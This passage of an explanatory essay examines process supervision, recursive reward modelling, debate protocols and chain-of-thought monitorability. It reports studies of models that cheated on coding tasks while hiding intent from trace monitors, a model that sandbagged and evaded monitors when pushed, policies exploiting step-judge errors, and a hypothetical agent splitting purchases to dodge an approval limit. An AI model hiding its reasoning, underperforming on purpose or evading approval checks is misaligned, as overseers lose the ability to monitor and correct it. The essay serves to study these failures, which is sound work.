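4. If no reported fault survives, the label is 1. Proofs that fit neither case go to an expert or drop out of the data.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotation entirely.

The stage in which reviewers used the verifier's analyses comes closest to RRM. Experts had first judged proofs and analyses without this help, as a user judges the first agent in an RRM chain. The verifier trained on those judgements then helped people judge more proofs. Their judgements trained the next verifier, which trained the next proof writer. This stage also resembles Leike's example of a plan and its largest weakness, because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues give the same reason for automating the work.

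The recursion was shallow. Each proof had two levels of judgement above it, the verifier's analysis and the meta-verifier's assessment, but people judging proofs had only one level of assistance. Later rounds used the same arrangement on harder proofs without adding a level. The last two rounds don't meet the definition of recursive reward modelling because they no longer included the person whose judgement it is meant to improve.

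The system also isn't process supervision in the usual sense, because the verifier gives one score to the whole proof, and that score is used to train the writer. The verifier is instructed to examine the key steps and any that seem doubtful, so its score is based partly on inspecting steps, but the feedback is on the result.

With a large search, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the best proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's own grades.

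There is much less evidence about the judges. Adding the meta-verifier to training raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without reducing the accuracy of its scores, but the meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings. A verifier trained to get high ratings from a model will tend to get them even if its analyses have improved less than the ratings suggest. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no agreement rate.

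That rate matters for step 4 because if every analysis misses the same flaw, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier is trained to approve proofs like it. The competition search has the same weakness. A single model wrote and checked the proofs, so its 64 approvals are much weaker evidence than 64 independent ones.

### When a lower judge is wrong

Some studies measured what happens when a later judgement relies on a faulty earlier one. Wen and colleagues ran their chain of critiques with models in every role and broke down accuracy by whether the two compared items had reached the right answer. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B.

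| Items compared | Critique of answers | Critique of critiques | Third-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The model almost always accepted whatever the two items agreed on. When they disagreed, it did only slightly better than chance. Gemma2 9B, another small model, recovered from two wrong answers 13.6% of the time, but from two wrong items at the third level only 2.7% of the time. This is partly expected, because both items are more likely to be wrong on a hard question, which the judge would probably get wrong anyway. The extra level of judgement corrected very few shared mistakes, though neither model had special training in critique.

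People's results were less consistent. In the three combinations of test and model described earlier, they did slightly worse at the third level of critique, where they judged the models' critiques of critiques, than at the second. In a fourth combination, the English test with Qwen2.5-72B, their accuracy rose from 64% at the second level to 72% at the third. The difference is about five questions, which is too few to show that a third level helps in general.

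*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier project at Ought, in which researchers built programs that answered questions about research papers by calling a language model several times. A developer compared a program's answers with known correct ones, used a tool that recorded every call to find the step that had failed, and repaired or divided that step. This put into practice the kind of literature review that Stuhlmüller and Byun had proposed.

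In one case, the program had to determine whether a clinical trial used a placebo and, if so, describe it. The first version picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from that. It misclassified 14 of 48 trials, and in all 14 it had missed the paragraph that most clearly stated there was a placebo. A revised program asked about every paragraph and combined the answers, which raised accuracy from 71% to 98%. The share of placebos it described correctly rose from 25% to 65%, though this was measured on only 20 trials.

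The developers had also added steps that followed their own reasoning, in which the program listed the trial's groups and checked whether any had received a placebo. According to the records, these steps contributed almost nothing. A simple keyword search also reached 94% on classification, though it described only 10% of the placebos correctly. Steps that a person finds sensible may therefore not be the ones that make a program accurate.

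In a second case, about how many participants had kept to their treatment, Reppert and colleagues measured how an earlier error affected a later step. The original program answered 53% of the questions correctly. When they replaced the paragraph it had chosen with the correct one and left the answering step unchanged, accuracy rose to 77%. Mistakes in choosing the paragraph therefore accounted for about half of the errors.

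This is an early example of people supervising steps, but not of RRM. The developer had the correct answers throughout, used a debugging tool rather than a trained assistant, and applied their judgements to repairing the program rather than training a reward model. Reppert and colleagues expected that developers would eventually automate the workflow, which might bring it closer to RRM if people still supervised the result.

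### Training on easy problems and judging hard ones

Another approach is to give the human judge no help with hard problems, in the hope that the trained judge will generalise to them. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) treated levels 1 to 3 of the MATH problems as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained policies and reward models on solutions and labels for the easy problems, but could use only the questions from the hard ones. They tested both on 500 problems from all five levels.

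A 7-billion-parameter policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier policy trained on all levels. A 34-billion-parameter policy scored 52.5% when a reward model helped choose among 1,024 solutions to each problem. By comparison, majority votes among 256 solutions from 34-billion-parameter policies trained on easy problems scored between 43.4% and 46.0%. Using reward models for selection helped more on the hard levels.

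The breakdown for the smaller policy is less encouraging. The training algorithm PPO uses scores as rewards, while DPO trains on pairs of better and worse solutions.

| Training of the 7B policy | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of solutions to easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO on easy problems, final-answer rewards | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| PPO on all problems, with PRM scores | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
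| DPO on easy problems, with PRM scores | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO on all problems, with PRM scores | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

Nearly all the improvement came on easy problems. On hard problems, accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points, or about three problems. DPO reached the same 34.0% without training on any hard problems, and did worse when it also trained on them. The PRM's judgements of hard solutions were therefore not necessary for the headline result.

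The PRM behind the 34.0% learned from Math-Shepherd's labels, not from human judgements of steps. Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop training by testing on 500 other problems from all five levels, so answers to some hard problems did influence the result.

Training a policy on all problems, using scores from a PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels, raised accuracy on the hard levels from 12.2% to 14.9%. But PPO on easy problems with final-answer rewards alone reached 14.1%. The evidence for easy-to-hard generalisation is therefore stronger for choosing among solutions than for training a policy.

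Later results are also mixed. GenPRM was trained only on MATH problems, yet it did well at locating errors in solutions to the harder Omni-MATH problems. But the best PRM in Pandit and colleagues' tests scored less than half as well on recent competition problems as on *ProcessBench*. A developer without expert judgements of the harder work wouldn't know where a PRM had begun to fail.

### Which systems qualify as RRM

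RRM requires that a trained assistant help people judge, and that the next agent be trained on those assisted judgements. The table shows whether each entry meets both conditions and whether researchers measured how a lower judge's errors affected the level above.

| System | Trained assistant helps people judge | Assisted judgements train the next agent | Effect of lower errors measured |
|---|---|---|---|
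| GenPRM and ThinkPRM | No | No | No |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, with human reviewers | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, last two rounds | No, models replace people | No | No |
| Recursive self-critiquing | Partly, using models not trained as critics | No | Yes, between models |
| Iterated Decomposition | No | No | Yes, between steps |
| Easy-to-hard PRMs | No | No | No |

Only the middle period of DeepSeekMath-V2 meets both conditions, and the studies that measured how errors spread didn't train the next agent on assisted judgements. So none of them measured c, the factor in the earlier error model that determines whether mistakes shrink or grow along the chain. Researchers could estimate c by having experts grade a random sample of the verifier's judgements after every round, without seeing its analyses, and comparing the error rates from one round to the next.

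## Errors that no single step reveals

A step judge can be right about nearly every step it sees and still approve bad work. The argument may be too long to search for the flaw, or the flaw may be something the argument leaves out. The written steps may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Recursive reward modelling also divides evaluations into parts, so it shares some of these problems.

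### A flaw that nobody can locate

In AI debate, one model splits its case into smaller claims and another chooses which claim to dispute, until they reach a claim that a human judge can settle directly. Researchers hoped that an honest debater would always be able to steer the judge to a flaw. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that honest debaters often couldn't do this when people played both sides in debates about physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that an honest opponent couldn't locate. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument, and as far as they could tell, someone could build one for every physics question they were studying.

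Suppose someone claims that 8,633 is prime. If it isn't, it must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, about 92.9. There are 24 primes below that, so the argument has 24 steps, from "2 does not divide 8,633" to "89 does not divide 8,633". The first 23 steps are true, but the last is false because 89 × 97 = 8,633.

A critic can know that the argument is wrong without knowing which step is false. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. A computer can quickly confirm that dividing 2⁸⁶³² by 8,633 leaves a different remainder, so 8,633 isn't prime. But this test doesn't show which step is false, so a critic who relies on it can only give each step a 1 in 24 chance of being false.

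A judge can check 24 short divisions, but Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime and that nobody is known to have factored. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. An opponent who could reliably tell which claim was false could factor the number.

They also give a general recipe. A debater defending a false claim F chooses a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but the opponent doesn't know which. The debater can defend each in the same way, which gives four statements with one false, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements. A judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one, so the argument would nearly always look the same as an honest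 one made of 1,024 true statements.

Step scores don't solve this. A PRM with no more information than the critic would score each of the 24 divisions 23/24, or about 0.96. The whole argument would then score 0.96 under the minimum rule and 0.36 under the product rule, although the chance that every step is correct is zero. The product is wrong because these scores don't take the earlier steps into account. If the first 23 divisions are correct and the number isn't prime, the last must be false, but inferring this requires some information about the conclusion.

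Process supervision's one defence is that a PRM scores every step instead of a sample. Barnes and Christiano note that, with enough computing power, debaters could write out their whole proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them. Such a checker is essentially a PRM, and a competent one would catch the false division. But this works only for arguments short enough to write out in full, in steps small enough to check, and nobody can check a step such as "RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X".

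RRM is also vulnerable to such errors. In a reply to a reader, Barnes described the equivalent problem for iterated amplification, of which RRM is an instance. A model may divide a task into questions that include some it can't answer, and people can't always tell such a division from a good one without working through the whole tree of questions. Leike's example of a plan and its largest weakness likewise assumes that the critic can find the weakness. But the user in RRM, unlike a judge of a fixed trace, can change the question. For example, the user could ask an assistant to run the remainder test, and then reject the claim without finding the false step. This works only if such a shortcut exists and the user has a reason to trust it. Barnes worried that an expert's suspicion of an argument may come from long experience with similar problems and so be hard to justify to a lay judge.

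Judges can't distrust all long arguments either, because honest ones are often long. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of each of two honest arguments about the physics problems and already had about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws.

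### Estimating instead of finding

A later protocol removes the need to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer, and Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim in question is true.
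2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the difference and loses if she predicted the opposite.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

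For example, suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9, Alice says this is too high, and his estimates for the subclaims imply 0.6. Alice gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by a weight that increases each round, and Bob loses the same amount. Alice also gets a starting reward, which is larger the more Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

Now suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime and neither debater can find a factor. Bob has run the remainder test, so he gives the claim a probability of 0 and Alice gets no starting reward. When she lists the 24 divisions, he states that exactly one is false and that all are equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 23/24 probability of being correct. This is consistent with his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing at this step. She then has to pick a division and say whether 23/24 is too low or too high. If she says it is too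 low, she gains 1/24 in 23 cases out of 24 and loses 23/24 in the other. Her average gain is therefore zero, and Bob has defeated the argument without knowing which division is false.

A dishonest Bob could try the same thing against a true claim. The number 8,641 is prime, and proving it takes the same 24 divisions. Alice knows that all 24 results are true, so if Bob again insists that one is false, she can honestly say his estimate is too low, but she gains only 1/24 each time.

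How much it helps depends on how stable the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the main conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. For the 24 divisions, ρ is 24, because if each has a 1/24 chance of being wrong, it could be certain that one of them is. Evidence that accumulates is more stable. Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 8 of 12 studies do, two of the 8 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority disappears at most 20% of the time, even if the errors are correlated, so ρ is 4.

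Their main theorem has two parts:

- *Completeness.* If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable way to split the problem, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average by telling the truth, where d is the depth of the recursion. This holds whatever Bob does.
- *Soundness.* For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average reward to about P/ρᵈ⁺¹, where P is how often her answers are right. This Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice, and the result holds even if her arguments are unstable.

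Without stability, the protocol may therefore reject true claims, but it still doesn't reward Alice for false ones, which is the safer way to fail. However, the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows as ρᵈ. With d = 3, that is on the order of 64 debates if ρ is 4 and about 14,000 if ρ is 24.

This matters for process supervision because the rule that a solution is sound only if every step is valid has a ρ equal to the number of steps, the largest value possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might have debaters write mathematical proofs in a form that a program can check, and keep this kind of debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

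The guarantees also have limits. The size of the Bob in the proof includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims but over a billion for ten, so Alice would have to split the 24 divisions over several rounds. The proof shows that a good Bob exists but constructs him using the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the co-authors found and fixed. The work is theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to use the protocol to train language models.

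RRM could borrow the idea of asking an assistant how likely a piece of work is to contain a flaw that the assistant can't find. In the experiments of Saunders and colleagues, a model's estimate of whether a summary was flawed contained information that its critiques left out. But the user can't check a bare probability. In the debate protocol, Alice tests Bob's estimates by trying to exploit them, and RRM as first proposed has no equivalent test.

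### What the steps leave out

An argument can also be wrong without containing a false step. Suppose the review of iron supplements accurately describes two trials that found a benefit and concludes that the evidence favours taking the supplements, but doesn't mention a third, larger trial that found no benefit. The conclusion is reasonable given only the first two trials, so a judge would have to know about the third already to object.

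Barnes and Christiano met a related problem in their debates. A dishonest debater could make claims that were each correct but together had a misleading implication, so an opponent who had to dispute a single claim had none to dispute. They solved this by adding a question to each round, which asked which answer was better given everything said so far in the round. The opponent could then dispute the implication. A PRM that multiplies step scores has no such question. A developer could add a score for the whole solution, but that would bring back the hard judgement that splitting the solution into steps was supposed to avoid.

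RRM requires the user and the assistants to cover every aspect of the outcome that matters, so it has the same problem if they overlook one. If the agent leaves something out, an assistant can still catch it by looking for it. For example, the user could train an assistant to search for relevant trials that a review has missed, and people could grade its work fairly easily by looking up the trials it names. But if nobody thinks to ask who funded the trials, RRM can miss a conflict of interest just as a PRM can.

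A series of steps can also be harmful even when each step is harmless. Suppose an AI agent buys laboratory equipment and needs approval for any purchase over $5,000. It places ten orders of $900 each. Every order is within the limit, but together they cost $9,000. A judge might notice the pattern if it sees all the earlier orders, but not if it sees only the current one. Showing a judge only the premises that a step cites helped models check arithmetic, but it risks hiding patterns like this.

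One way to catch such errors is to judge both the small steps and the whole sequence. OpenAI expanded this kind of monitoring after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. The article gives no figures for how many harmful sequences the system catches.

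In RRM, the user judges the outcome as a whole, so they would see the $9,000 bill. The method has more trouble when the combined effect appears only later, or when two assistants each report a different half of the pattern. Someone then has to connect the two reports, and in a long chain of assistants, the user sees little of the detail that would make the connection obvious.

### Valid steps that didn't produce the answer

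So far the trace has at least been the argument behind the answer. But a model can reach its answer in one way and write down another, as Uesato and colleagues cautioned. Whether a trace is valid and whether it reveals what the model is doing are separate questions:

| What the model writes | Is it a sound solution? | Does it reveal how the model got the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A derivation that it used to find the answer | Yes | Yes |
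| A correct derivation, after copying the answer from a leaked key | Yes | No |
| A plan to hard-code the outputs that a test expects | No | Yes |

A PRM that judges validity would approve the second trace and reject the third, but the third is more useful for detecting cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is being deceptive, so a trace full of errors can be highly monitorable.

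The evidence was fairly encouraging before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in September 2026. OpenAI found that models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't seem to make monitoring meaningfully harder. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, though it used more computing power. Asking follow-up questions also helped. Another OpenAI study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, treated this as reassuring because a model that can't control what it writes while reasoning has difficulty hiding anything there.

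Astra weakened that reassurance. The trade publication Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of how well a model can control its reasoning trace rose from 16.1% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 60.9% for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

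These evasion results come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside unrelated text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol. But the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports decreases in OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations. According to the card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability was "significantly lower" than Sol's across most output lengths.

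In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags depended partly on reading the trace, a model whose trace was less incriminating would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better. The improvement may well be real, but a comparison based only on the models' actions would be more convincing.

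Changes in how models compute could leave less written reasoning for a step judge to read. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so it can do more computation between written tokens. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were alarmed mainly by the precedent, not necessarily by the effect on Astra itself. They feared that other companies would take the technique further until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. A step judge could then evaluate only an explanation written for it.

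RRM depends less on the trace because it rewards outcomes. Readers can judge a novel without knowing how its author thought of it. But an evaluation assistant's report is also text written by a model and could be persuasive without reflecting how the assistant reached its conclusion. This matters less when the user can check the report, for example by rereading a passage listed as inconsistent.

### Writing for the judge

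Training can widen the gap between how good a trace looks and how good it is, because a policy can learn to exploit a step judge's mistakes. This is one reason DeepSeek dropped PRMs from its training.

Suppose a policy can't complete a proof, and its judge misses about 90% of invalid steps, as Llama 3.3 70B did in the tests by Pandit and colleagues. The policy can leave a gap, which the judge always marks as incorrect, or write a plausible but invalid step. Training will strongly favour the invalid step, which is harder to notice than a gap. An ORM that checks the final answer would reward the proof only if that answer happened to be right, but many proofs have no final answer to check.

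A similar effect appears when training penalises traces for revealing bad intentions. In the best-known example, reported in 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its trace. The model learned to leave such intentions out of the trace but continued to cheat. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduces this on models with public parameters. After being rewarded for both completing the task and satisfying the monitor, the models could produce harmless-looking traces while still misbehaving.

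These monitors were meant to detect misconduct, not invalid steps, so the results don't prove that ordinary process supervision makes reasoning deceptive. But both methods reward text according to how a reader judges it. If a PRM really verifies every step of a proof, the policy can get a high reward only by writing a valid proof, whereas a model can pass a check for bad intentions simply by leaving them out of its reasoning.

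Developers sometimes apply this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of traces in Opus 4.6's training. Exposure makes the models' traces less trustworthy as evidence that they haven't learned to hide anything, though it doesn't establish that they have.

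### Whether training should reward the trace

Researchers therefore disagree about whether to reward reasoning traces. Some want to reward sound steps so that the policy learns to reason well, while others want to leave the trace unrewarded so that it continues to show what the policy is doing. OpenAI has supported both positions at different times. In 2023 it argued that process supervision helps alignment by training models to produce reasoning that people endorse. In September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning which, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning but still penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.

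The case for leaving reasoning traces alone is that they may reveal something the output conceals. Training pushes a model to make its outputs look good, but a trace that receives no reward of its own is under less pressure to look good. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), warns that this property may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company to lead the creation of an industry standard.

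Leaving the trace unrewarded also has drawbacks. Outcome supervision can reinforce false steps, as in the face-mask problem, and can leave the trace hard to read, as it did with R1-Zero. The trace can also become less informative, since a model may get better at controlling what it writes even when the trace isn't rewarded. The published descriptions of Astra don't establish why its monitorability fell, so Astra is not clear evidence for either side.

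Which side is right probably depends on what the trace is for. In a mathematical proof, people want the steps themselves. If the steps are valid and complete, the theorem is true however the model found them, so rewarding validity does little harm as long as the judge is accurate. When an agent takes actions, people read its trace to learn why it is acting. A plausible justification written after the fact would be worse than no explanation, because it could persuade them to approve an action they would otherwise have questioned.

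A developer could try to get both benefits by separating the reasoning from the finished solution. The policy would first reason in text that receives no reward, then write a solution whose steps a judge scores. The solution could be rigorous and readable, and developers could still monitor the reasoning. But the same network writes both, so habits it learns from writing solutions might also appear in the reasoning, and developers would have to measure whether they do.

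RRM fits this arrangement well because it needs to reward only the outcome. The difficulty returns if the evaluation assistants read the agent's working and the user's verdict depends on what they find. That verdict trains the next agent, which could learn to leave out of its working anything the assistants would report. Having assistants interpret what is happening inside an agent, as Leike and colleagues suggest, carries the same risk. Developers could keep such findings out of the reward and use them only to audit the agent. Even then, if they discard every agent that fails the audit and retrain until one passes, they select for agents that pass, either by behaving well or by hiding more.

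Outside auditors may help detect this. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research study its models during training and internal use. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months assessing, among other claims, whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. If monitorability began to fall during training when a new reward was introduced, the timing would suggest a cause that a low score on the finished model would not.
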